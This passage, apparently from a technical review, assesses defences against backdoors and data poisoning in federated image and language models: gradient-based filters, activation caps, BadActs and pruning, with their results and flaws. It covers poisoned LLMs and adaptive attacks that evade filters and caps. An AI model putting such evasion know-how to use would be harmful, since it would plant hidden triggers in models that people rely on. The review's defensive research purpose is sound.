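Simple counts are less useful for text when the trigger is a writing style or the output is a free-form answer. ONION, CUBE and GraCeFul use a language model to look for suspicious examples or words.

ONION looks for words that don't belong by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the text's perplexity changes (*Expose Backdoors on the Way*, 2022). A nonsense word makes the text harder to predict, so deleting it causes a large change. ONION is less suited to whole-sentence triggers, because deleting one word leaves the rest of the sentence in place.

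CUBE groups examples by the internal representations that a model computes for them, and discards the outliers. The operator has to train a model on the suspect data first, then train again on the cleaned data. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces GraCeFul, which is designed to avoid the extra training. It uses *gradients*, which show how training on a single example would change the model's parameters. A backdoor makes many different inputs produce the same output, which is simpler to learn than ordinary question answering, so poisoned examples tend to have similar gradients. GraCeFul sorts the gradients into two clusters and discards the examples in the smaller one.

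*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these filters on Llama-2-7B with all the training data in one place. One-tenth of the examples were poisoned with a backdoor that made the model add a malicious link to its answer. CUBE caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples and GraCeFul caught 89% to 100%. Both reduced the attack success rate to zero or nearly zero. ONION left the success rate above 90% in 10 of the 16 tests and lowered accuracy on clean questions.

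The filters can discard much of a dataset that contains no poison. GraCeFul kept only 52% of the clean examples in WebQA, a set of web-search questions, and CUBE kept 57% of those in CoQA, a set of conversational questions. GraCeFul always makes two clusters, so it always discards something. When most of the examples are poisoned, it discards the clean ones instead, so an operator should run it on the whole synthetic dataset and not on each class separately.

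GradSentry is an alternative that scores each example without comparing it to others. It measures how widely an example's gradient is spread across different directions:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the $j$th largest singular value, which measures the gradient's strength in one direction, and $k$ is 16. The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and near 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones, and GradSentry caught all of them at every poisoning ratio from 1% to 90%. On WebQA, nearly half of the examples it discarded were clean. Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and pads the poisoned questions and answers with ordinary text to lower the score, and GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. They did not test a stronger attacker who directly optimises the poisoned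 text to minimise the score.

### ProtegoFed

Clients in a federation can't put their data in one place, and a single client may have too few examples for clustering to work. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, which appeared in March, adapted GraCeFul's approach to this setting. Their method deals with scattered poisoning and assumes that the server and all the clients are honest. The filtering happens once, before the first round of training:

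1. Each client receives the shared model and computes a gradient for each of its own examples. It uses only one small matrix of 16,384 parameters, part of the adapter in the model's last layer.
2. The client applies a cosine transform to each gradient, compresses the results to two dimensions, and clusters them. It then sends the server the centroid of the largest cluster, which is the average of the uncompressed gradients in it.
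3. The server clusters the centroids from all the clients. It averages those in the largest cluster and sends this global centroid back to every client.
4. Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as an extra point and clusters again. It keeps the examples in the same cluster as the global centroid and discards the rest.

The last two steps matter when most of a client's data is poisoned, because the client would otherwise mistake the poisoned cluster for the clean one. The global centroid corrects this as long as the largest group of clients has mostly clean data. Clients also measure how well separated their clusters are and keep all their data if the separation is weak.

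The cosine transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves. If $g$ is the gradient matrix, the transform is

$$\hat g = C_M\, g\, C_N^{\top}, \qquad C_D(k,n) = \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2D}\right)$$

with $\alpha_0 = \sqrt{1/D}$ and $\alpha_k = \sqrt{2/D}$ for every other $k$. In one dimension, the constant sequence (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0), all in the slowest wave. The alternating sequence (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes about (0, 0.77, 0, 1.85), mostly in the fastest.

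Zhao and colleagues attribute ProtegoFed's success partly to this transform, because models learn backdoors mainly through low frequencies. But the transform only rotates the data, so it doesn't change the distances or angles between gradients. GraCeFul then discards all but the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies, which changes the distances, but ProtegoFed's equations keep every frequency. Clustering the original gradients should therefore give ProtegoFed essentially the same result, so the useful signal is probably in the gradients themselves.

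#### Results with evenly spread poison

The main experiments divided four question-answering datasets evenly among 25 clients, giving each client 136 to 200 examples. One-tenth of each client's data was poisoned. The triggers were odd tokens, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the input, and a biblical writing style. The clients trained adapters for 100 rounds.

ProtegoFed caught 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate was zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the four triggers:

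| Dataset | No defence | Krum | FreqFed | CUBE | GraCeFul | ONION | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 76.8 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 43.1 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| FreebaseQA | 80.1 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 98.7 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 28.1 | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| NQ | 99.4 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 98.7 | 9.3 | 76.2 | 0.0 |

Krum and FreqFed compare client updates, so they were unlikely to work when every client had poisoned data. CUBE caught none of the poisoned examples, although it had caught almost all of them when all the data was in one place. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each client had too few examples to train the model CUBE needs. GraCeFul did better but missed up to a third of the poisoned examples. ONION damaged ordinary text so badly that accuracy on clean WebQA questions fell from 46% to 10% in one test.

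The 92% figure comes from WebQA with the combined trigger, where ProtegoFed missed 26 of 325 poisoned examples, though the paper's text gives 99% for what seems to be the same test. The missed examples would make up about 0.9% of the remaining data. In the paper's other tests, a backdoor seems to start appearing when about 2% of the data is poisoned. The attack also succeeded only 21% of the time without a defence, so reducing its success rate to zero is less impressive here than elsewhere.

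ProtegoFed also worked on nine models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, though its precision varied. With the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, about half of the examples it discarded were clean. When no data was poisoned, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

#### Uneven poison, adaptive attacks and cost

In the non-IID tests, each client's share of poisoned examples varied. When the shares were drawn at random between 0 and 40%, ProtegoFed caught at least 98% of the poisoned examples and the attack success rate stayed at zero, while GraCeFul caught as little as 34%. In a harder test, poisoned examples could make up more than half of a client's data. The global centroid accounted for most of the difference between the methods, since ProtegoFed caught only about half of the poisoned examples without it.

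In another test, most of the data was poisoned on 60% of the clients, which were split into two groups with different triggers and outputs. ProtegoFed caught 11% of the poisoned examples without the global centroid and 99% with it. The 40% of clients with mostly clean data were still the largest group with similar centroids. If both poisoned groups had used the same attack, their centroids would probably have formed the largest cluster, and the clients would have kept the poisoned examples.

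These tests varied how the poison was spread, but apparently not the subject matter of the clients' clean data. A children's hospital, for example, could discard good scans if the global centroid is based mostly on adult scans. Anyone planning to use ProtegoFed in such a federation should test this first.

The evidence on adaptive attackers is thin. Zhao and colleagues tried to disguise the backdoor by linking one trigger to four different outputs, and ProtegoFed caught only 62% of the poisoned examples. The attack still failed, but even without any defence it succeeded only 0.75% of the time. The test therefore shows that poisoned examples can evade the filter, but not whether they can do so and still create a working backdoor.

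Filtering adds little time. On WebQA, the clients' first clustering took 12.43 seconds, the server's clustering 0.07 seconds and the local correction 0.39 seconds, together about 1% of the training time. Training was still faster overall because filtering left less data to train on. But the server has to see each client's centroid separately, so this step can't run under ordinary secure aggregation. A centroid is an average of gradients and reveals less than a single example's gradient would, but the paper doesn't measure how much it reveals.

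### Would it work against a compromised shared model?

As it stands, ProtegoFed doesn't address the main attack, because it filters the clients' own data, which is clean. The server could instead run GraCeFul or GradSentry on the synthetic dataset, since it has all the examples in one place. There are two reasons to doubt that the published results would carry over to that dataset.

The backdoors used to test GraCeFul, GradSentry and ProtegoFed all produced the same malicious sentence with a link. But poisoned synthetic data for a classifier contains only ordinary labels such as "cat" or "healthy", which may leave a much weaker mark on the gradients. Gongshen Liu co-wrote all three papers, so independent tests would be valuable.

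The other concerns the model that computes the gradients. If it already has the backdoor, the filter may lose its signal. For a language model's output layer, Zhao and colleagues give the gradient of one example as

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top}$$

At each position $t$ in the answer, $p_t$ is the model's predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the model's internal representation. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which shrinks as a model learns the backdoor, as described earlier for scattered poisoning. If a backdoored model gives a token in the malicious sentence a probability of 0.99, the error is a fortieth of the error for an ordinary answer token with a probability of 0.6. Most of the gradient then comes from the normal part of the answer, so the poisoned example would look much like a clean one.

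This is an inference from the formula that none of these experiments tested, and it could be wrong. If most clean examples still had large gradients, the small gradients of the poisoned ones might form a recognisable cluster. GradSentry's score also ignores the size of a gradient, so shrinking a gradient would not by itself change the score.

Image classifiers provide stronger counter-evidence. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) deliberately used a model that had already learned the backdoor. It measured the gradient of the raw score for an image's label, which shows how that score responds to changes inside the network. This gradient doesn't include the prediction error, so it doesn't vanish when the model becomes confident. Clean and poisoned images reach the target label through different features, so their gradients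 point in different directions. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method caught 96.66% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. It needs at least one trusted clean image per class.

This method suits a server that pre-trains a classifier on synthetic images. The server could train a disposable classifier on the suspect dataset, use it to filter the images, and then train the real classifier from new random weights. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on real photographs, with about half of the target class poisoned, which is close to the 64% in Li and colleagues' main experiment. The test still needs to be repeated on synthetic images.

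Another option is Confusion Training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). The defender adds clean examples with random labels to the training data, so that the model fails to learn the ordinary classes but still learns the backdoor. Examples whose given labels the model still predicts are then suspected of being poisoned. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found that this approach is limited when only the last few layers of a pre-trained model are trainable, because many clean examples then look just like poisoned ones. The poison in that test was in the new training data, not the pre-trained model, but the result shows that a filter may stop working when most of a foundation model is frozen.

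Researchers could test this inference directly by running the same filters on the same poisoned dataset with two copies of a model, one clean and one with a known backdoor. They should repeat the test with backdoors of different strengths and include poisoned examples with a trigger the model has never encountered. If the inference is right, GraCeFul and ProtegoFed would catch fewer examples of the familiar trigger as the backdoor got stronger, but would still catch examples of the new one. The method of Yuan and colleagues should catch examples of both triggers only after the model has learned both.

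Until someone runs that experiment, an operator should filter synthetic data before training on it and compute the gradients with a model from a different source. The experiment should also record the attack success rate after training on the filtered data. A perfect filter would stop poisoned data from renewing a backdoor, but it would not remove one already in the starting weights.

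## Limiting neuron activations during training

Bi and Li's defence for federated systems changes the model instead of the data by capping the activations of some neurons. If a trigger pushes some activations far above their normal range, a cap just above the normal maximum should block the trigger and leave ordinary inputs almost unaffected.

The defence closely follows MM-BM, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) developed in *MM-BD* to repair a single downloaded classifier. MM-BM fits the caps on a small set of clean images. A federated server may have no clean images, so Bi and Li fit the caps on the synthetic dataset, even though it may be poisoned.

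### Why a trigger should produce large activations

A trigger looks nearly the same in every poisoned example, while real fractures vary widely between scans. Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier therefore overfits to the trigger. The trigger also has to outweigh everything else in the image, which they show for a linear classifier.

Let $x$ be a clean image of class $s$, $v$ the trigger and $t$ the attacker's target class. The vectors $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the classifier's weights for the two classes. Suppose that after training, the labelled class of every example outscores every other class by at least $\tau$. The clean image and its mislabelled, triggered copy then give

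$$w_s^\top x - w_t^\top x \ge \tau, \qquad w_t^\top (x+v) - w_s^\top (x+v) \ge \tau$$

Adding these inequalities removes $x$:

$$w_t^\top v - w_s^\top v \ge 2\tau$$

If $\tau$ is 5, the trigger has to shift the scores by at least 10. Canceling the evidence for a fracture takes 5, and making "healthy" win by the same margin takes another 5. The same argument applies whether a compromised generator or a malicious client poisoned the example.

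However, it only concerns the total shift. A deep network could produce a shift of 10 through one neuron with a very large activation or through hundreds of neurons with slightly raised activations, and capping activations is much less useful in the second case.

### How the server fits the caps

In each round, the server first merges the clients' models by distillation, as before. It then does the following:

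1. It runs the synthetic images through two versions of the merged model, one with caps and one without. In the capped version, any activation $v$ above its cap $z$ becomes $z$, so the neuron outputs $\min(v, z)$.
2. It adjusts the caps to make them as small as possible while keeping the two versions' outputs similar.
3. It checks how much accuracy the caps cost on the synthetic images, and changes the pressure on the caps accordingly.
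4. It sends the clients the weights without the caps. The clients receive the caps only when training ends.

Bi and Li capped the activations of the last layer in each of ResNet-18's four stages. They do not say whether each neuron had its own cap. MM-BM uses one cap per channel, a group of neurons that detect the same feature in different parts of the image. Using one cap per channel here would require 960 caps, compared with about 11 million parameters in the model.

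The second step minimises this loss:

$$H(Z,\lambda)=\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x;Z)-g_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_{l}\lVert z_l\rVert_2$$

Here $D$ is the synthetic dataset, $g_c(x)$ is the original model's score for class $c$, and $\bar g_c(x;Z)$ is the score with the caps $Z$ in place. The first term penalizes changes to the scores, and the second penalizes large caps $z_l$ in each layer. Bi and Li match the original scores rather than labels because a model may classify synthetic images poorly, and the caps should not be tuned to correct those errors.

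The penalty weight $\lambda$ starts at 1. If the caps lower accuracy on the synthetic data by less than an allowed amount, the server raises $\lambda$, which tightens the caps. If accuracy drops by more than that amount, the server lowers $\lambda$. The step size is 1.1, and the server presumably multiplies or divides $\lambda$ by it, as in similar algorithms.

Suppose a neuron's activation never exceeds 3 on ordinary scans, but the trigger raises it to 12. The neuron feeds into the "healthy" score with a weight of 0.8, and its activation is capped at 3.2.

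| | Ordinary scan, at most | Triggered scan, no cap | Triggered scan, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 12 | 3.2 |
| Contribution to "healthy" | 2.40 | 9.60 | 2.56 |

Suppose the triggered scan shows a fracture, and the rest of the network gives "fracture" a score of 6 and "healthy" a score of 1. Without the cap, the neuron raises the "healthy" score to 10.60, which gives "healthy" a probability of 99% if these are the only two classes. With the cap, "healthy" scores 3.56 and its probability falls to 8%. Ordinary scans are unaffected because the neuron never reaches 3.2 on them. In practice, the loss also penalizes large caps, so some caps end up low enough to cut into normal activations, and accuracy falls a little.

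The clients train without the caps, and the next round of distillation starts from their uncapped models, so the caps never influence the weights. After 50 rounds, the weights should be as backdoored as they would have been with no defence, and the final set of caps is the only protection. An operator could probably get similar protection by fitting the caps once, after the last round. Refitting them in every round could give the server a better starting point for the next fit, and it would help if an operator deployed a model before the end of training.

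### Results against a compromised shared model

Bi and Li tested the caps in almost the same system as the main image experiment by Li and colleagues. The poisoning ratio was again 20%, and the trigger was a small patch. The server spent five iterations per round on the caps. The table gives the attack success rate without and with the caps, in per cent, followed by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

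| Setting | Images | Client data | Same architecture | Accuracy lost | Mixed architectures | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10 | IID | 92.67 → 4.68 | 3.14 | 93.36 → 5.98 | 2.46 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 90.43 → 19.15 | 0.16 | 91.56 → 20.17 | 0.00 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100 | IID | 88.99 → 8.34 | 4.70 | 89.31 → 9.92 | 3.80 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 81.61 → 2.47 | 4.60 | 84.19 → 3.36 | 4.18 |
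| Cross-device | CIFAR-10 | IID | 96.31 → 11.81 | 4.08 | 96.44 → 16.57 | 2.06 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 92.90 → 19.67 | 1.75 | 92.22 → 23.13 | 1.41 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100 | IID | 90.96 → 13.98 | 2.66 | 90.90 → 14.17 | 3.38 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 89.24 → 8.91 | 2.45 | 89.02 → 9.69 | 1.45 |

This is a large improvement on the aggregation rules, none of which got the attack success rate below 43% on these images. On non-IID CIFAR-10, however, 19% to 23% of triggered images still received the target label. Part of that is probably ordinary error, since unattacked models in the experiments by Li and colleagues gave 8% to 11% of such images the same label. On CIFAR-100, the rate for unattacked models was only about 0.5%, so the backdoor likely accounts for nearly all of the 14% that remained in the cross-device IID system.

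The accuracy losses are also larger than they look. The cross-device classifier for IID CIFAR-100 was right only 20.30% of the time before the defence, so a drop of 2.66 points removes about an eighth of its correct answers. With non-IID data, Bi and Li tested each client's model on that client's own local test set, where a few classes dominate. If the caps damaged a class that is rare in most clients' data, the average accuracy would barely change.

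### Results against malicious clients

Bi and Li also tested the caps against client-side attacks, using CIFAR-10 in the cross-silo system. They compromised two of the ten clients and tuned the attacks to keep them strong. The triggers were a patch (BadNet), a faint image mixed into the whole picture (Blend) and a wave pattern (SIG). The table again shows attack success rates without and with caps, and the accuracy lost:

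| Attack | IID | Accuracy lost | non-IID | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.48 | – | 0.24 |
| BadNet | 96.50 → 29.25 | 3.50 | 60.38 → 30.08 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 90.04 → 41.27 | 6.80 | 92.36 → 37.36 | 1.43 |
| SIG | 85.42 → 22.43 | 6.36 | 73.52 → 36.34 | 2.14 |

The caps at least halved the success rate in every case, but the attack still worked on between 22% and 41% of triggered images. A 30% success rate would not deter an attacker who can try several inputs. The caps can supplement outlier checks against malicious clients, but these results don't justify dropping the checks.

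The caps did much worse here with the same kind of patch, even though they were presumably fitted on clean synthetic data this time, which should have helped. One possible reason is that the compromised clients retrained the backdoor on real photographs in every round, and the tests also used real photographs. A backdoor learned from DALL-E's images may favor its target label by a smaller margin on photographs, which would make it easier to suppress. Bi and Li do not test this explanation.

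### Fitting caps on poisoned data

The loss treats the original model's scores as correct for every synthetic image, including the triggered ones. In the example above, lowering the cap from 12 to 3.2 changes the score for "healthy" on a triggered scan by 7.04. The defender wants this change, but the loss counts it as an error of 7.04², or about 50.

With 1,800 triggered images, and considering only this neuron, the part of the loss that depends on the cap is

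$$1800\,\big[0.8\,(12-z)\big]^2+\lambda z$$

for caps between 3 and 12. This is smallest when $12 - z = \lambda/2304$. At the starting value of $\lambda = 1$, the cap would fall by only 0.0004. After 50 increases of 10%, $\lambda$ would be about 117 and the cap would still be 11.95. Reaching 3.2 would take a $\lambda$ of about 20,000.

The MM-BM loss avoids this by dividing the first term by the number of images and classes. With 10,000 images and ten classes, a $\lambda$ of about 0.2 would be enough. Bi and Li's printed formula has no such division, although their code may include one or may sum the errors over small batches. Anyone implementing the defence should check the scaling, because it could determine whether the caps have any effect on poisoned data.

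The accuracy check has a similar problem if the server measures accuracy against the dataset's own labels. A cap that blocks the trigger makes the model classify triggered images correctly, but these answers count as errors because the images' labels are poisoned. Since these images are 18% of the dataset, a perfect defence would appear to lower accuracy by 18 points. Bi and Li allow a drop of 10 points, so even if the caps did no harm to clean images, the server would start loosening them once they had corrected 1,000 of the 1,800 triggered images.

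The measured results are much better than we would expect from this arithmetic, and the paper does not explain why. Repeating the experiment with caps fitted on clean and poisoned versions of the same dataset, at several poisoning ratios, would show how much the poisoned data affects the results.

In the meantime, an operator can filter the synthetic data before fitting the caps, or let the clients fit them. A hospital could fit its own caps after training without sending any scans to the server. This would avoid the privacy problem that leads Bi and Li to rule out defences that need clean, real data. Wang and colleagues needed only 20 clean images per class to reduce the success rate of one patch attack from 99.9% to 1.8%, and fitting took about 25 seconds on one graphics card. The hospital would need examples of every class, since caps fitted without cardiac scans, for instance, might suppress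 features that matter for those scans. Under scattered poisoning, the hospital would also need to filter its own data first.

### The backdoor stays in the weights

Activation caps suppress a backdoor only while they are in place. If a hospital converts the model to another format and the conversion drops the caps, the backdoor works again at full strength. The same could happen if a developer reuses the weights as the starting point for another product. The operator should store the caps as part of the model, include them in the hash and signature, and test the file that will run.

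Further training on poisoned data could also restore the backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) repaired a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets images in several ways, then trained it on a few more poisoned examples. After pruning, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. The experiment did not include caps, but caps leave even more of the backdoor in place than pruning, which removes some neurons. A federation that distils on poisoned data gives the model far more than 50 poisoned examples in every round.

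### Triggers that stay under the caps

Bi and Li's shared-model tests used only patches, which this defence handles well. Wang and colleagues also tested a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image. It raised activations only slightly above their normal range, and MM-BM left the attack success rate above 99%. Using 500 clean images per class instead of 20 lowered the rate only to 53–55%. An attacker who can edit the finished dataset could easily add such a pattern.

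The caps did work against a clean-label attack, which label checks would miss, and cut its success rate from 94.13% to 1.82%.

The same paper's detector, MM-BD, can find the chessboard backdoor even though the caps cannot remove it. For each class, the detector searches for the input that gives that class the largest margin over the others, then checks whether any class's margin is unusually large. It found 87% to 90% of the chessboard backdoors on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean models. It needs no images, so a server could run it without trusting the synthetic dataset. But very uneven class sizes can cause false alarms, which is a concern in non-IID federations.

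*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) improves on MM-BM with caps that limit those winning margins directly. These caps reduced the chessboard attack's average success rate to 26.19%, although results varied widely between models. The paper also adds a check that runs each new input through the model with and without the caps, and flags the input if its margin changes much more than is normal for clean images. For flagged inputs, the model gives its best answer other than the suspect class. In the worked example, "healthy" wins by 4.60 without the cap and loses by 2.44 with it, a change of 7.04, while the change for an ordinary scan is zero. With this check, the chessboard attack succeeded 0.45% of the time. Hospitals could use the check too, since they receive the weights and the caps and have clean scans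 for setting the threshold.

An attacker who expects caps can also train the backdoor to stay below them. Bi and Li did not test this, but the 2023 paper did, with an attacker who controlled all of the training. The attacker repeatedly estimated the caps and penalised triggered images for exceeding them. Results for increasing penalties, in per cent, were as follows:

| Weight of the penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
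|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without a defence | 90.03 | 88.68 | 82.33 | 77.77 |
| Attack success with caps | 2.48 | 15.76 | 39.40 | 53.08 |
| Attack success with caps and the added check | 0.13 | 0.30 | 5.57 | 2.28 |

The attacker lost a lot of clean accuracy by evading the caps, and a buyer might notice the drop. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence is robust. The result is reassuring about this particular attack, but a better-designed one might lose less accuracy. None of these attackers trained directly against the added check.

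The attack is most relevant to downloaded weights, because a compromised generator does not control the training. Malicious clients are an intermediate case. Bi and Li withhold the caps during training so that these clients cannot adapt to them. This secrecy is weak protection, because the attacker in the 2023 experiment worked out the caps using the model and a few clean images, and every client has both.

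### Language models

Bi and Li tested only image classifiers, all based on ResNet-18. Its neurons use ReLU, a function that never outputs a negative number, so an upper limit is enough. In many language models, activations can also be strongly negative, and a trigger could push them in either direction. When Wang and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that allows negative values, they used both lower and upper limits, and the attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 4.77%.

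*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets upper and lower limits on neuron activations in language models that classify text. It first records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activations on clean text. For each new text, it counts how many neurons are more than three standard deviations from their means. If activations follow a normal distribution, about 25 of the 9,216 block outputs in a 12-layer BERT model would fall outside that range by chance. If a text has many more, the method treats it as suspicious and pulls its activations back within the limits. It leaves other texts unchanged, which protects accuracy.

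BadActs tested the suspicion score on four datasets with four kinds of trigger, including a writing style and a sentence structure. On average, the score ranked a triggered text as more abnormal than a clean one 95.80% of the time, compared with 86.09% for the best of three earlier detectors. The limits and the score both need clean validation data, so in a federation the clients must do this work too. BadActs is the closest evidence for a federated news classifier, but it covers only models that already have a backdoor when they arrive, and it does not test rounds of client training or distillation.

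The evidence conflicts on whether backdoors in text-generating models have a distinct internal signature. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found a small set of internal features that were active across several kinds of backdoor, from jailbreaks to biased answers. Suppressing these features made the attacks less successful, and amplifying them produced the backdoor behaviour on clean prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly traces backdoors to particular neurons and removes them. Both results suggest that a defence could target specific features or neurons, but neither shows that a simple upper limit on activations would work.

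Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, give a reason to doubt that capping activations would stop a backdoor in a language model. They studied models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger, learned during pretraining, switches the output to another language, such as French. They compared attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Three to six of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. If a trigger uses the same components as ordinary French text, and at ordinary strength, no activation is high enough for a cap to catch. Lowering the cap would also damage the model's French. Before relying on caps in a federated chatbot, an operator should plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and measure whether its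 trigger pushes any activations out of their normal range.

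## Removing a backdoor after training

An operator may learn of a compromise only after training, for example when a provider announces that someone tampered with its generator. The safest response is to discard the model and retrain from a trusted starting point. Alternatively, the operator can prune neurons, train the model further on the clients' clean data, or distil a new model from a cleaner one.

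| Option | Data | Cost | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Clients' own data | Every round again, and possibly more rounds | The new starting model and any new synthetic data |
| Prune | Clients' own data, to run the model but not to train it | One or two exchanges with the clients | The clients' reports, and that the backdoor uses neurons clean data seldom activates |
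| Fine-tune | Clients' own data | From a few local steps to dozens of rounds | The clients' data, and that the backdoor fades |
| Distil | Examples without triggers, with or without labels | Training one new model, plus the cost of a clean teacher | The teacher and the examples |

### Retraining from a trusted start

Much of the research on recovery concerns federated unlearning, which removes one client's influence from a trained model. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a method where the server stores every client's updates and later subtracts the malicious client's updates. Another paper with the same main title, *Federated Unlearning* (2022), reports a method that brings the attack success rate close to that of a fully retrained model after one more round of training.

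Both methods work only if a client planted the backdoor. When it comes from a compromised shared model, there is no malicious client to remove. Even if the server subtracted the updates of all ten hospitals, it would return to the starting weights, which already contain the backdoor.

Retraining can reuse the hospitals' scans, because they were never poisoned. The main drawback is the time it takes, especially if the operator also trains without a foundation model. The Gboard predictor, for example, needed nearly twice as many rounds without synthetic pre-training. Switching to a trusted foundation model would avoid most of that extra time.

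The new run should not reuse anything from the old one that could carry the backdoor, including the synthetic dataset, any copies that clients downloaded, and most saved checkpoints. Every checkpoint is suspect if the starting weights contained the backdoor, but if an attacker introduced it by swapping the distillation dataset in round 20, the checkpoint from round 19 should be clean.

If the attacker altered a known model and the publisher still has the original, a possible shortcut is for the operator to add the total change from the clients' training to the original weights, then run a few more rounds. This might work if the original and altered weights are close enough, but it appears to be untested. It would not help if the server had also distilled on poisoned data, because the changes from distillation would be mixed into later rounds.

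### Pruning the least active neurons

Pruning relies on the idea that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger and are nearly silent on ordinary inputs. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, adapted this idea to a server that has no access to the clients' data:

1. Each client runs the trained model on its own examples and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. A "neuron" here is a channel, which detects one feature across the whole image.
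2. The client ranks the neurons by activity and sends the server only the ranking.
3. The server averages the rankings and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
4. It stops when accuracy on a validation dataset drops too far. If the server has no suitable dataset, the clients test the pruned versions and report their accuracy.

Suppose three hospitals rank five neurons, with 1 for the least active:

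| Neuron | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |

Pruning 20% of the neurons removes A. In a second version of the method, the server sets a pruning rate and each client votes on which neurons to remove. At a rate of 40%, A gets three votes, B two and C one. Voting reveals less about the clients' data and gives a malicious client less influence. Either version should also work with secure aggregation, since the server needs only averages or totals.

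This method has one advantage against an inherited backdoor, which is that the clients are honest and their data contains no triggers. Under scattered poisoning, triggered examples in the clients' data could keep the backdoor neurons active and protect them from pruning. In either case, the server should not validate on the suspect synthetic dataset, because its wrong labels would make a successful repair look like a loss of accuracy.

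Li and colleagues tested pruning against the foundation-model attack and removed 20% of the neurons after training ended. The table gives the attack success rate before and after pruning, in per cent:

| Setting | Dataset | Client data | Same architecture | Mixed architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10 | IID | 93.83 → 84.79 | 93.77 → 72.55 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 92.13 → 62.98 | 92.69 → 64.73 |
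| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100 | IID | 87.31 → 77.84 | 88.13 → 81.05 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 83.37 → 64.85 | 86.89 → 71.01 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10 | IID | 96.36 → 84.79 | 96.45 → 87.19 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 93.54 → 71.60 | 92.47 → 72.91 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100 | IID | 89.58 → 83.79 | 89.36 → 84.06 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 81.64 → 64.78 | 85.23 → 62.22 |
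| Cross-silo | AG-News | IID | 76.07 → 37.81 | 79.17 → 62.88 |
| Cross-silo | AG-News | non-IID | 71.00 → 65.66 | 76.96 → 71.17 |

After pruning, the backdoor still succeeded about 62% to 87% of the time on images and 38% to 71% on text. Two rows list the same result, 84.79%, and the same loss of accuracy, 0.56 points, so one of them is probably a copying error.

Pruning's advantage over a norm threshold was its small loss of accuracy, at most 2.90 points, but the threshold gave a lower attack success rate in 9 of the 16 image settings, including all eight with CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues nonetheless call pruning the most effective defence they tested, and suggest that it helps because it happens after the poisoned distillation has stopped.

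That small loss suggests the server could have pruned more. In their own tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues removed 60% to 80% of the neurons in the layer. Even so, pruning alone lowered the attack success rate below 10% in only 5 of 18 cases with rankings and 7 of 18 with votes. Pruning almost eliminated a backdoor that turned a 9 into a 1, but one that turned a 9 into a 5 still worked 99.9% of the time. Some neurons serve both the backdoor and normal classification, so the server can't remove them without damaging the model.

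Wu and colleagues therefore added two steps. After pruning, the clients fine-tune the model for about ten rounds to recover accuracy. The server then sets unusually large weights in the pruned layer to zero, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that layer's weights:

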